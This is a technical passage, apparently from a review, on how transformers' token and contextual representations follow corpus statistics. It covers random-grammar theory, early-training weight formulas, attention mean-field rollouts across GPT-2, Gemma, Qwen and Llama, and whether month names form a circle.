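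Real phrases vary in length, so a learner doesn't know where a span starts. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) let every symbol become either two or three others. A pair of neighbouring tokens may then be a complete span, part of a longer one, or the end of one span and the start of the next. Their algorithm measures how strongly each pair and triple correlates with the symbol at the top of the tree, subtracts the part of the triple correlations that comes from pairs, and groups what remains. They prove that it recovers the rules from exact statistics when the vocabulary is very large. The amount of data that convolutional networks and transformers needed grew with the vocabulary at the rate predicted from the algorithm. However, these networks were trained to name the top symbol using labels in the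 training data, which next-token prediction doesn't provide.

Parley and colleagues conjecture that a network needs at least as many layers as the grammar has levels to learn this efficiently. The algorithm makes that plausible, but it differs from the gradient descent used to train networks. In 2024 Cagnetta and Wyart had no proof that training finds the hidden symbols. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) supplies one for a particular kind of network and training procedure, by proving a result for each layer and chaining the results. Parley and colleagues still consider such a description of training well out of reach for ordinary deep networks.

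### Tests on ordinary text

English has no known table of rules, so the tests on real text concern how the usable length of context grows with the amount of data. If correlations between tokens fall off as distance to the power −β, the usable context should grow as P^(1/(2β)), where P is now the amount of training text. Cagnetta and Wyart measured a β of about 1.4 for correlations between characters in Shakespeare's plays, so doubling the usable context should take about seven times as much text. When they trained transformers with different context lengths, each one stopped improving at roughly the predicted amount of data. Wikipedia articles gave similar results.

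Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turned this into a prediction of how fast the loss falls. They combined β with a second exponent, γ, which describes how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. The excess loss should fall as P to the power −γ/(2β):

| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent of the loss |
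|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 |

Transformers modelled on GPT-2 and LLaMA followed these predictions closely. The value of γ comes from the losses of trained models, because nobody can count enough long contexts to measure it directly. It was nearly the same for a model based on counting and for Mamba, so it is probably a property of the text. The usable context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, far less than in current language models.

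These results support the part of the theory about range. They don't show that the networks group phrases by hidden symbols, since correlations could decay the same way in many kinds of text without a grammar. They also don't concern the geometry of the vectors.

### Pairs first, combinations later

The first evidence that networks learn pair statistics before more complicated ones came from image classifiers. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) showed that these classifiers first use the means and covariances of their inputs and only later use statistics that involve more than two variables at once.

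Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) extended this to text in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. They made "clones" of a natural-language dataset that keep only the interactions among up to a chosen number of tokens. During training, a transformer stopped improving on interactions among few tokens while it continued to learn interactions among many. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, also cites Chang and Bergen (2025), who found that early in training, language models form a subnetwork for predicting a token from the one before it.

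The reason for the order is less certain. *Position* raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in natural data tend to be simple. This would make little difference for the months, because their seasonal pattern is both simple and spread over many words.

A separate question is whether the geometry from pair counts survives later learning. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports that networks early in training do well on artificial data that match only the low-order statistics of the real data, and that they lose this ability later. Their later predictions evidently depend on more than those statistics. In the random grammar, by contrast, a network has to keep what it learned first, because it can find X and Y only by combining P, Q and R. If real text is enough like the grammar, early structure should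 persist in the layers that feed the later ones, even if the last layer no longer shows it.

### Layers as repeated refinement

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) gives depth a different role. Its theory assumes the usual softmax output and uses the unembedding vectors as token vectors.

The first theorem concerns the token vectors. For two tokens v and w, let

Γ(v, w) = 1 − Σ_c √( P(c | v) P(c | w) )

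where the sum runs over contexts c and P(c | v) is the probability that an occurrence of v has context c. Γ is the squared Hellinger distance. It is 0 if the tokens occur in the same contexts equally often and 1 if they never share a context. If the model predicts perfectly and d is the distance between the two token vectors, then

1 − exp(−b²d²/8) ≤ Γ(v, w) ≤ 1 − exp(−B²d²/8)

Here b² and B² are lower and upper bounds on how much the context vectors vary along the directions in which token vectors differ. The theorem assumes that b is above zero, so two tokens must have the same vector if and only if they have the same contexts. An average prediction error of ε loosens both bounds on √Γ by √(ε/p), where p is the frequency of the rarer token.

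The second part of the theory concerns the layers. Wang calls a representation self-consistent if the vector at each position is a smooth function g of the vectors at the positions in its context. Applying g everywhere then leaves the whole set of vectors unchanged. Wang assumes that such a representation exists, that applying g to any two candidate sets of vectors brings them closer together by a factor κ below 1, and that one block of layers can imitate g with an error of at most δ. After L applications of the block, the distance from the self-consistent representation is at most

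κ^L D₀ + δ (1 − κ^L) / (1 − κ)

where D₀ is the distance at the start. With κ = 0.8, δ = 0.02 and D₀ = 1, for example, the bound is 0.47 after four applications and 0.25 after eight, and it can never fall below 0.1. More repetitions shrink the first term, but only a better block can lower the floor.

Ordinary transformers have different weights in each layer. The bound extends to them if every layer approximates the same g, which is a strong assumption. In the random grammar, by contrast, one layer recovers P, Q and R and the next recovers X and Y. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis also found different geometries in the middle and last layers of their transformers, which is hard to reconcile with every layer approaching the same target.

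Wang tested the theory on an artificial language with 48 token types in 16 groups of three. The members of a group are interchangeable, and the groups belong to four larger communities. The next token depends on the previous three and their order. Wang trained small transformers with 16-dimensional vectors on 500,000 examples. Each transformer applied a block of one or two layers repeatedly, with the same weights each time.

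The distances between the groups' average token vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the true values of Γ, over all 120 pairs of groups. This is much better than the theorem guarantees. The best prediction error was 0.074, so for a token of average frequency (1/48) the error term is about 1.9, while √Γ never exceeds 1.

For the layers, Wang computed the ideal vector for each context, meaning the one that gives the best predictions with the trained token vectors. In a model that applied a one-layer block eight times, the average squared distance from the ideal fell by a factor of 3.9 between the first and last applications, at a fairly steady rate. But the extra repetitions hardly improved the predictions:

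| Block | Applications | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1 | 0.144 |
| One layer | 2 | 0.119 |
| One layer | 4 or 8 | no further improvement |
| Two different layers | 1 | 0.074 |

Two different layers did much better than one layer applied twice, although both models have the same depth. The two-layer block has nearly twice as many parameters, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, it suggests that extra layers helped more by doing something new, as in the grammar, than by repeating a correction.

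### Groups and distances, but no circles

The theory of random grammars predicts that vectors form one cluster for each hidden symbol, with different spellings of the symbol having nearly the same vector. Because the rules are random, nothing makes symbol 3 more like symbol 4 than like symbol 9, so the symbols have no order that could produce a circle or a curved line.

Months could in principle be the hidden symbols. "Early March" and "mid-March" might be two spellings of one symbol, and the correlations of these symbols with distant seasonal words might depend only on the gap between months. The table of spans would then have the translation symmetry that Karkada and colleagues' proof requires. But the proof also requires that training factorize the table, and the work on grammars shows only that networks group spellings of the same symbol, not how the vectors of those groups are arranged.

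Wang's theorem comes closer to predicting the shape because it predicts distances, and a complete set of exact distances would fix the shape. But its bounds are too loose for that. If B is twice b, they determine each distance only to within a factor of two. On a circle of twelve months, months two steps apart are only 1.93 times as far apart as adjacent months, so the theorem couldn't guarantee that a month's nearest neighbours are the months next to it.

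The prediction objective also does not fully determine the shape of the context vectors. Any invertible linear map can be applied to them without changing the predictions, provided that its inverse transpose is applied to the token vectors. Such a map can flatten a circle into a thin ellipse. Wang argues that repeated blocks favour representations without extreme stretching, but not any particular shape. Even an exact version of the distance theorem would cover only the token vectors, since the theory has no corresponding formula for distances between contextual representations.

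## Transformer weights early in training, written as corpus counts

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) predicts the weights of a multi-layer transformer from ordinary text, which no theory described so far does. Its predictions cover the first steps of training, when the weights are still close to zero.

Their transformer has no MLPs and only one attention head per layer. The residual stream has one coordinate for each token in the vocabulary. At the start, each position has a 1 in the coordinate of its own token and 0 everywhere else. Every weight matrix therefore has one row and one column per token, and each entry relates one token to another:

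- The attention matrix of a layer scores how strongly each token attends to each other token. A separate list of numbers adjusts the score for distance.
- The value matrix of a layer transforms the vectors that the head averages.
- The output matrix, after the last layer, turns the residual stream into scores for the next token.

Gradient descent trains all the matrices together by repeatedly changing each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η scales each change.

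### Three tables of counts

The formulas for the weights combine three tables. To illustrate them, suppose a corpus consists of two equally common sentences, "red car stopped" and "red truck stopped". The model predicts the second and third words of each sentence, so half of its input tokens are "red", a quarter are "car" and a quarter are "truck".

The bigram mapping B records which token comes directly after which:

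B(i, j) = P(i) P(j | i) − P(i)/n

where n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, here four. The entry for "red" followed by "car" is ½ × ½ − ⅛ = ⅛. For "red" followed by "stopped" it is −⅛, because that never happens.

The interchangeability mapping is the product BᵀB. Its entry for two tokens is large if the same tokens tend to come directly before both. "Car" and "truck" never share a sentence in this corpus, but both follow "red". Their entry is 0.023, equal to the entry for "car" with itself, while the entry for "car" and "stopped" is −0.039.

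The context mapping Φ records which tokens occur anywhere earlier in the text. At each position where i comes next, j makes up some fraction of the preceding tokens. Φ(i, j) is the sum of these fractions divided by the total number of positions, minus the column average. "Stopped" comes next at half of the positions, and half of the tokens before it are "red", which gives ¼. The column average is 3/16, so the entry is 1/16, which is positive even though "stopped" never directly follows "red".

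Im and colleagues computed the tables for TinyStories and listed the 30 tokens most strongly associated with each of several words. The lists include these:

| Table | Word | Some associated words |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | red | ball, car, dress, balloon |
| Interchangeability | happy | sad, excited, scared, proud |
| Context | fish | pond, lake, water, boat |

These tables depend on word order, whereas M* treats "March April" and "April March" alike. Also unlike M*, they don't divide by how common the words are, so frequent words have much larger entries than rare ones.

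### Where the formulas come from

If all the weights start at zero, the model initially gives every next token the same probability, 1/n. Whenever token j follows token i in the text, gradient descent raises the score that i gives to j and lowers the scores that i gives to all tokens by an equal amount. Averaged over the corpus, these changes add up to exactly B, so after one step the output matrix is ηB. The other matrices don't change yet because their error signal has to pass through the output matrix, which was still zero.

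In the second step the signal reaches the value matrices. All attention scores are still zero, so each head takes a plain average of the text so far, which brings in Φ. The value matrix becomes approximately η²ΦᵀBᵀ. Together, the value and output matrices turn an attended token into next-token scores proportional to ΦᵀBᵀB. If "fish" often appears somewhere after "pond", attending to "pond" raises the score of "fish". It also raises the scores of words that are interchangeable with "fish", even if they have never appeared near "pond".

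The attention matrices start to change in the third step. At each position, ΦᵀBᵀB measures how much attending to each earlier token would raise the score of the actual next token. The gradient step increases the current token's attention to earlier tokens that would raise this score more than average and decreases its attention to the others. Averaging these changes over the corpus gives a table Q with one entry for each pair of current and earlier tokens.

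Q can't be computed from pair counts alone. Each contribution to it depends jointly on the current token, an earlier token and the next token, and the comparison with the average also involves the other earlier tokens. So even this early in training, the attention weights depend on statistics that M* leaves out.

By the same reasoning, the output matrix gains about ηB at every step, so after s steps it is about sηB. The update to the value matrices is proportional to the output matrix, which has grown by one unit at each earlier step, so after s steps the value matrices have grown by 0 + 1 + 2 + ... + (s − 1) = s(s − 1)/2 units. The update to the attention matrices is proportional to the product of the output and value matrices, so they start growing even later and stay tiny for longer.

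Every layer receives the same update because all layers have almost the same input, almost the same error signal and nearly uniform attention. The value matrices are so small at this stage that no layer changes the residual stream much, so the input to the last layer is almost the same as the input to the first, which is the tokens themselves. In the backward pass, the residual connections carry the error signal past the upper layers almost unchanged.

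The theorem therefore applies to deep networks, but depth has no distinct effect in it. To a first approximation, three layers with identical small value matrices act like one layer with a value matrix three times as large. Any specialization among layers, like that in the random grammars, must develop after the period these formulas describe.

### The theorem and its limits

The terms derived above are called leading terms because they are the largest part of each matrix early in training. Im and colleagues prove bounds on the error from keeping only these terms after s steps, for sequences of T tokens. The error is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all entries.

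| Matrix | Leading term | Bound on the error | Coefficient at s = 5, η = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | sη B | 3s²η² | 0.025 |
| Value | ½s(s − 1)η² ΦᵀBᵀ | 12s³η³ | 0.00025 |
| Attention | (3·C(s, 4) + 2·C(s, 3)) η⁴ Q | 13s⁵η⁵T | 0.00000002 |

Here C(s, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from s. The adjustments for distance follow the same rule as the attention matrix, except that the comparisons are averaged by distance instead of by token.

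For sequences of T tokens, the number of layers L can be at most √T/4. The number of steps s times the learning rate η can be at most 1/(12L) and at most 5/(8√T). With sequences of 200 tokens, the model can therefore have at most three layers. With three layers and a learning rate of 0.005, it can be trained for at most five steps.

The theorem also covers weights that start at small random values instead of zero, provided that η is at least 1/T and the values come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of at most η²/(T²n). For a vocabulary of 3,000 words and the settings above, the largest allowed standard deviation is about 2 × 10⁻¹³, whereas GPT-2's initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.02.

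The bound for the attention matrix is also very loose. If η is at least 1/T, as the version with random starting values requires, the bound is more than a thousand times the coefficient of Q. The entries of Q are products of small frequencies, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the attention matrix resembles Q. When the weights start at exactly zero, a small enough learning rate solves this problem. For realistic settings, the evidence that the formulas hold comes from experiments.

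### A three-layer model trained on stories

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer version of their transformer on 65,536 TinyStories sequences of 200 tokens, with a vocabulary of the 3,000 most common words. They then computed the cosine between each learned matrix and its leading term, treating each matrix as one long vector.

With a learning rate of 0.005, no cosine fell below 0.998 in 100 epochs. With a rate of 0.05, every cosine was at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. The loss fell from 8.00 to 5.35 over those 100 epochs. The results were similar when they used 10,000 word pieces instead of whole words, although they trained that model for only 10 epochs.

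The formulas thus work far outside the range that the theorem covers. Each batch contained 2,048 sequences, so an epoch had 32 steps and 100 epochs had 3,200. The theorem covers only five steps at the lower rate and none at the higher rate.

The model was still early in training, however. A loss of 5.35 means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 210 equally likely words. The cosines also compare only the directions of the matrices, so they don't test the predicted growth rates. Frequent words have the largest entries and influence the cosine most, so a matrix could score 0.99 even if its entries for rarer words, such as the months, were quite wrong.

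In another experiment they removed the leading term from one matrix at a time and measured the loss again:

| Leading term removed from | Loss |
|---|---|
| No matrix | 5.349 |
| Attention matrix of one layer | 5.350 to 5.361 |
| Value matrix of one layer | 6.19 to 6.53 |
| Output matrix | 8.29 |

Without its leading term, the output matrix predicts worse than uniform guessing, which would give a loss of 8.01. The learned attention matrices do match Q, but removing Q makes almost no difference at this stage. The growth rates suggest this difference in importance, and it probably means that the heads were still doing little more than averaging the preceding text.

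### Pythia-1.4B and its MLPs

Pythia-1.4B is an open language model with 24 layers, 16 attention heads per layer and MLPs. Its developers published checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), which makes it suitable for studying early learning. The theorem doesn't cover Pythia because the model has MLPs and multiple attention heads per layer. The theorem would also require sequences of at least 9,216 tokens for 24 layers, and Pythia was trained on sequences of 2,048.

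Pythia's vectors have far fewer coordinates than its vocabulary has tokens, so Im and colleagues couldn't compare its weights with the tables entry by entry. Instead, they gave the model each token by itself and recorded the vector after every layer. From these vectors they computed a covariance matrix, which measures how similar the tokens are to one another, and compared it with the covariance matrix for ΦᵀBᵀ, calculated from 100,000 web texts. For attention, they averaged the product of the key and query matrices over a layer's heads, converted it into scores between tokens and compared these with Q in the same way.

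Early in training, the token vectors agreed strongly with the prediction in all 24 layers, and the attention scores did so in every layer except the first. The agreement then weakened, starting in the earlier layers, though much of it remained at the last checkpoint examined. A second collection of web text gave very similar results. Individual heads also changed at different rates. In the three layers examined head by head, the heads diverged from one another sooner in layer 13 than in layers 2 and 24.

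The plots by Im and colleagues end at step 512. Pythia models train for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each (*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, 2025), so the comparison covers less than 0.4% of training. It also does not show how the vectors change with context, because every input was a single token.

Im and colleagues examined the role of the MLPs by repeating the comparison with each layer's MLP contribution removed from that layer's output. The results hardly changed except in the first layer, where the MLP seems to give the token vectors their predicted similarities. Im and colleagues suggest that early MLPs may do the same job as the value matrices in the theory. The results are encouraging for a theory without MLPs, but the test is limited because each layer's input still includes what earlier MLPs added. The input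 to layer 10, for example, includes everything added by the MLPs in layers 1 to 9, so the test can't show that the structure would form or survive without them.

Other evidence points to the first MLP. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) searched for small sets of weights that, by themselves, predict the next token from the current one as bigram counts would. Throughout the training of a smaller Pythia model and a version of GPT-2, the first MLP contained more of these weights than any other part of the network. The full model began to depart from bigram statistics more than a thousand steps before the subnetworks matched them most closely. At least for bigrams, later learning seems to build on the early statistics rather than erase them, though the subnetworks also spread to more layers as training continued.

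### What this implies for the months

Im and colleagues don't discuss months or circles. The following inference combines their formulas with Karkada and colleagues' argument about translation symmetry.

If B and Φ covered only the months, and each entry depended only on how many months later one month is than the other, both matrices would be circulant. The product of two circulant matrices is also circulant, so BᵀB, ΦᵀBᵀ and every other product of them would be too. The tables would not be symmetric, because "March April" is more common than "April March", but the inner products between the months' vectors would still depend only on the gap, so Fourier modes would still describe their geometry.

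The real tables cover the whole vocabulary, though, and each entry of a product is a sum over all the words in it. Suppose "snowy winter" is a common phrase but no other season has an adjective of its own. Even if the four seasons' entries with one another are perfectly symmetric, the word "snowy" increases the entry of "winter" with itself in BᵀB but not the corresponding entries for the other three, so the symmetry is lost. It returns if "rainy spring", "hot summer" and "windy autumn" are equally common.

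In general, some relabelling of the entire vocabulary must move every month forward by one and leave the counts unchanged. Words such as "in", which are equally associated with every month, can stay where they are. A seasonal word has to move to another word with the same associations one month later. If such a relabelling leaves both B and Φ unchanged, it also leaves their products unchanged, because it only reorders the terms of each sum. The months' block of every value matrix is then circulant. For the attention matrices, the relabelling must also preserve the joint counts of several tokens that go into Q.

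Real text can satisfy this only roughly. The seasonal model from the theory of word embeddings comes close, because it spreads many seasonal words evenly over the year, but the months would also have to be equally common. Karkada and colleagues assume that two months co-occur with probability P_i P_j multiplied by a function of the gap between them, so the frequencies cancel in M*, but they don't cancel in B or Φ. The word "may" is far more common than the other months, so its entries there would be far larger even if it had the same associations. Storan and colleagues found that a table that depends only on the gap fits the month counts well, but they tested M*, and the fit for B or Φ could be much worse.

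Frequency also seems to matter in trained models. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tested how well statistics of short word sequences can be recovered from the vectors of two language models. A token's log frequency was the easiest to recover. PMI, which corrects for frequency as M* does, was much harder to recover than the corresponding conditional probabilities.

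Because BᵀB sums over the vocabulary, January and February can be close in it when the same words come before both, even if the text never mentions the two months together. The early weights may therefore share the robustness of word embeddings, in which the months still formed a circle after all month-month counts were deleted.

In the transformer that the theorem covers, the resulting circle would be very faint. Each token starts with its own coordinate, so all twelve months are initially the same distance apart. After five steps, the coefficient of the value matrix is only 0.00025, and the circle only slightly distorts this equal spacing. The circle could become visible only as training continues and the value matrices grow.

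Symmetry in the weights may well last beyond the first few training steps. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied attention-only transformers on artificial tasks in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. In one task, the model sees "a b" and later another "a", and has to answer "b". Consistently replacing the tokens with others doesn't change the task. They prove that when the data have this kind of symmetry, weights that start out symmetric stay symmetric throughout training. The proof makes several simplifying assumptions, such as fixed value matrices. They show only in experiments that randomly initialized weights move towards symmetry.

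Their tokens come in interchangeable pairs with no order among them, so the result does not directly apply to circles. But the same reasoning should apply to a shift of the calendar. In the transformer of Im and colleagues, weights of zero are symmetric under any relabelling of the tokens. If one relabelling left all the corpus statistics unchanged, gradient descent on that corpus would preserve the symmetry at every later step, even after the leading terms stopped being accurate.

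Symmetry alone doesn't make the once-a-year wave the strongest. The leading terms are more informative because they give the size of each wave, calculated from the text. One could compute the months' part of ΦᵀBᵀ from Pythia's training data and check whether the months in its early checkpoints have the predicted shape. For later checkpoints, where attention no longer follows these corpus averages, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers a different starting point, the average attention between token types measured in the trained model.

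## Averaged attention carried through a trained network

Im and colleagues can calculate attention weights from a corpus only for the start of training. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) study trained models, so they measure attention instead. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, they run a model on a large sample of text and record the average attention from each token type (an entry in the vocabulary, such as "October") to each other type. They use these averages to predict how every layer changes the vectors of common tokens.

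Their predictions concern centroids. A type's centroid at a given layer is the mean of its contextual representations over all its occurrences in the sample. Because each type has one centroid per layer, centroids are the closest counterpart in a deep network to word embeddings. They are computed from ordinary text instead of a single prompt template.

Other theories of transformers use the term "mean field" for an approximation with infinitely many tokens or layers. In Rigollet's *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025), for example, tokens move on a sphere under idealized attention and eventually gather into clusters. Adler and colleagues instead use a mean field that is an average over real contexts in a network of ordinary size.

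### The average contribution of one head

Take one attention head and all the contexts that end in a token of type s. In each context, let A_st be the total attention that the last token pays to tokens of type t, and let v_t be the average vector that the head takes from those tokens. The head's average contribution to the centroid of s is then

E[Σ_t A_st v_t] = Σ_t ( E[A_st] E[v_t] + Cov(A_st, v_t) )

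where E is the average over those contexts. So far this is exact. The attention mean field is the table of average attention, P_st = E[A_st]. Two assumptions turn the equation into a prediction.

The first assumption is that the covariance is close to zero, meaning that a head does not attend more to a token when the token's vector has particular contents. Suppose a head transmits +1 when "bank" means a financial institution and −1 when it means a riverbank. In half of the contexts ending in "cash", "bank" has the financial meaning and receives an attention of 0.6. In the other half, it means a riverbank and receives 0.2. The true average contribution is ½ × 0.6 − ½ × 0.2 = 0.2, but average attention times average value is 0.4 × 0 = 0. A head that selects tokens by their meaning in context therefore violates the assumption.

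The second assumption is that the average vector the head takes from tokens of type t equals the vector it would take from their centroid. This would hold exactly if the head's map were linear and "bank" had the same average meaning near "cash" as elsewhere. In real models the map is not quite linear, because each layer first rescales its input vectors.

With both assumptions, the predicted contribution is

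ẑ_s = Σ_t P_st v(c_t)

where c_t is the centroid of t and v is the head's map. Each row of P adds up to 1, so P is itself a possible attention pattern, but one that depends only on token types.

### The algorithm

The method, which Adler and colleagues call a rollout, repeats this prediction through the whole network:

1. Start with the input embeddings as the centroids. (For GPT-2, add the average of its position vectors.)
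2. In the first layer, calculate ẑ_s for every type and every head.
3. Add the contributions of all the heads to the current centroid: m_s = c_s + Σ_h ẑ_s^h.
4. Apply the layer's MLP once, to the rescaled m_s, and add the result: c_s′ = m_s + MLP(m_s).
5. Use the new centroids as input to the next layer, and repeat steps 2 to 4 with that layer's own mean fields and weights.

The rollout fits no parameters and never replaces a predicted centroid with a measured one, so an error in an early layer affects all later layers.

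### Results for 1,000 common tokens

Adler and colleagues tested the rollout on samples of 1.5 to 2 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They tracked the 1,000 most frequent types, which account for about two thirds of the positions in the text. Rarer types share one column of P, and the marker at the start of each text has another. That marker receives 40% of all attention in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. For those two models, they measured attention on half of the documents and the true centroids on the other half.

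To score a prediction, they subtracted the mean of all centroids, computed the cosine between each type's predicted and true centroid, and averaged over types and layers. They also repeated the rollout with other attention weights in place of P:

| Attention used in the rollout | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mean field | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258 |
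| Token alone, with no surrounding text | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |
| The same average attention for every type | 0.786 | 0.682 | 0.430 |
| Attention spread evenly over the tracked types | 0.776 | 0.666 | 0.061 |
| Attention belonging to a different, random type | 0.672 | 0.616 | 0.245 |
| First layer's mean field in every layer | 0.561 | 0.712 | 0.591 |
| Mean field averaged over layers | 0.732 | 0.702 | 0.114 |

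The mean field does best in all three models. In GPT-2, its cosine is above 0.9 through the middle layers and stays above 0.75 at the last layer.

Attention explains only part of these scores, however. If every type receives the same average attention, each head adds the same vector to all the centroids, so it cannot separate one type from another. With this uniform attention, the rollout still scores 0.786 in GPT-2 because the input embeddings and the MLPs already determine much of the arrangement. The third row gives a similar baseline, from a model given only the start marker and the token itself. Over that baseline, co-occurrence counts provide about a third of the mean field's improvement in GPT-2 and about a quarter in Gemma.

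The last two rows suggest that attention changes in important ways from layer to layer. Part of the damage may be an artefact, though, because the test with the first layer's mean field gives each head the attention of the first-layer head with the same number, and same-numbered heads in different layers generally have unrelated functions.

### Qwen and the co-occurrence score of 0.258

Adler and colleagues traced most of the apparent complete failure of co-occurrence in Qwen-3-14B to a numerical instability that has little to do with co-occurrence.

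In all the models studied, a few coordinates of the residual stream have values far larger than the rest. These coordinates vary little with the input, but they dominate the size of the vector. Each layer divides its input by that size, so an error in one large coordinate changes the scale of all the others. Qwen's large coordinates stay close to their correct values when the mean field is used as attention, but drift away from them when co-occurrence counts are used, and later layers amplify the error.

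Adler and colleagues therefore fixed 53 of Qwen's 5,120 coordinates at the values they have in real text and repeated the rollout:

| Where co-occurrence counts replace the mean field | Mean cosine with the large coordinates fixed |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.826 |
| All 40 layers | 0.498 |
| First layer only | 0.547 |
| All layers except the first | 0.761 |

So the first layer accounts for most of the remaining damage too. Using co-occurrence counts in the other 39 layers together does only 0.065 of damage, slightly less than using them throughout GPT-2. Qwen's first layer evidently depends on something that the counts lack, but the score of 0.258 is a poor guide to how well the counts would work in an average layer.

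### Errors from the MLP, and the two Llama models

To find the sources of the rollout's error, Adler and colleagues started each layer from the true centroids and introduced the approximations one at a time. Even with exact attention, applying the MLP to the centroid lowered the cosine by 0.02 to 0.03 per layer on average. The two assumptions about attention then lowered it by at most about 0.005 each. The final error comes mainly from these small losses adding up over many layers.

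The MLP's output for an average input can differ from the average of its outputs. A ReLU, for example, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If half of a token's occurrences have an input of +1 and half have −1, the average output is 0.5, but the output for the average input is zero. In GPT-2, the cosine between the MLP's average output and its output for the average input falls from 0.995 in the first layer to 0.65 in the fifth and sixth. The centroid is less affected because the MLP's output is only one term in the sum and much of the disagreement is a shared error in length.

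In two Llama models from Meta, the mean field predicts attention in a single layer as well as it does in the other models, but the mean cosine for the full rollout is 0.719 in Llama-3.1-8B and only 0.499 in Llama-3.2-3B. In the smaller model, the error grows 17-fold in the second layer's MLP alone and then persists. About 25 of the MLP's 8,192 units cause nearly all of the nonlinear part of that growth. Errors from the first layer are large enough to push these units past a bend in their response, where a small change in input has a much larger effect.

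The worst errors fell on line breaks and punctuation, so Adler and colleagues removed those tokens and reran the analysis. The rollout still failed, with the largest errors now on words such as "but", "and" and "is". Adler and colleagues don't know why this model's units lie so close to the bend. An accurate table of attention isn't enough to predict geometry if the theory treats the MLP too simply.

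### Twelve months in one layer

Adler and colleagues don't test whether cyclic words such as months and weekdays keep their circular arrangement. The following example uses invented numbers to show what averaged attention and an MLP could each do to a circle.

Suppose that every month pays half of its attention to itself and a quarter to each neighbouring month, and that the head passes vectors on unchanged. A wave that goes round k times a year has the value cos(2πjk/12) at month j. Averaging it with these weights gives

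½ cos(2πjk/12) + ¼ cos(2π(j − 1)k/12) + ¼ cos(2π(j + 1)k/12) = (½ + ½ cos(2πk/12)) cos(2πjk/12)

So the head multiplies each wave by a constant and leaves its form alone. A transformer then adds the head's output to the original vector. A head whose map reverses the sign of its input would subtract it instead:

| Cycles per year (k) | Head output | Original plus output | Original minus output |
|---|---|---|---|
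| 1 | 0.93 | 1.93 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The head's output keeps the circle and damps the ripples. In the earlier word-embedding example, the once-a-year pair had about 2.9 times the variance of the next pair. The ratio is 4.5 in the head's output and 3.6 after the addition. If the head reverses the sign, the ratio after the addition falls to 0.2 and the circle nearly disappears. The attention weights are the same in both cases, so P alone is not enough to predict what happens to the circle.

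The damping also depends on which months attend to which. Averaging can remove a slow wave before a fast one. For example, if each month attended equally to itself and to the month six months away, the once-a-year wave would vanish and the twice-a-year wave would be unchanged. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that softmax attention always acts as a low-pass filter, meaning that repeated averaging removes rapid variation, but its theorem concerns variation between positions in one input, whereas the waves here run over token types.

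The weights needn't be symmetric in time either. If each month attended equally to itself and the previous month, the once-a-year wave would keep 97% of its size and shift by half a month, so the months would still lie on a circle.

Unlike this kind of averaging, an MLP can create waves that were absent from its input. Applying a ReLU to the wave cos(2πj/12) sets its negative half to zero. For twelve months, the result is the sum of a constant, the original wave at half its size, a twice-a-year wave with amplitude 0.23, a four-times-a-year wave with amplitude 0.06 and a small alternating pattern.

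A single ReLU unit also singles out one month. If the MLP has twelve such units, each peaking at a different month, their combined outputs treat all the months alike. The inner products between the months' vectors still depend only on the gap between the months, but the twice-a-year pair now has about a fifth of the circle's variance. This bends the flat circle into the shape of a Pringle, even though the text statistics haven't changed.

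In this example, every step treats the months alike, so each layer preserves the symmetry even though the sizes of the waves change. For a trained network to preserve the symmetry, its value maps, MLPs and attention, including attention to words other than months, would also have to treat the months alike.

The high average scores for 1,000 types can't confirm that this happens. Suppose all the months share a component of length 10, which sets them apart from other words, and lie on a circle of radius 2 around it. A prediction that puts all twelve at the centre loses the circle, yet its cosine with each true vector is 10/√104, or 0.98.

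The paper discusses months only in its analysis of individual heads. In one GPT-2 head, the average output for month names departed from the mean field more than for most types, and two other heads showed a stronger effect. When Adler and colleagues checked individual occurrences in that first head, the difference almost vanished. They therefore warn against inferring a head's function from averages over types. Since month names are among the tracked types, plotting their predicted centroids layer by layer would be a simple next experiment.

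### The first 128 steps of training

To study training, Adler and colleagues used a second kind of average, which takes account of the tokens in each context. Let n_t be the number of times that type t occurs in the text so far, and let W_st be the average attention that s pays to each occurrence of t. The attention that s pays to t in this context is then approximately

n_t W_st / Σ_u n_u W_su

For example, if W is 0.1 for "red" and 0.3 for "car", they receive 25% and 75% of the attention in a context consisting of one of each. The substitute also replaces the head's map with its average output for each type. It therefore depends on which tokens are present and how often they occur, but not on their order or their meaning in that context.

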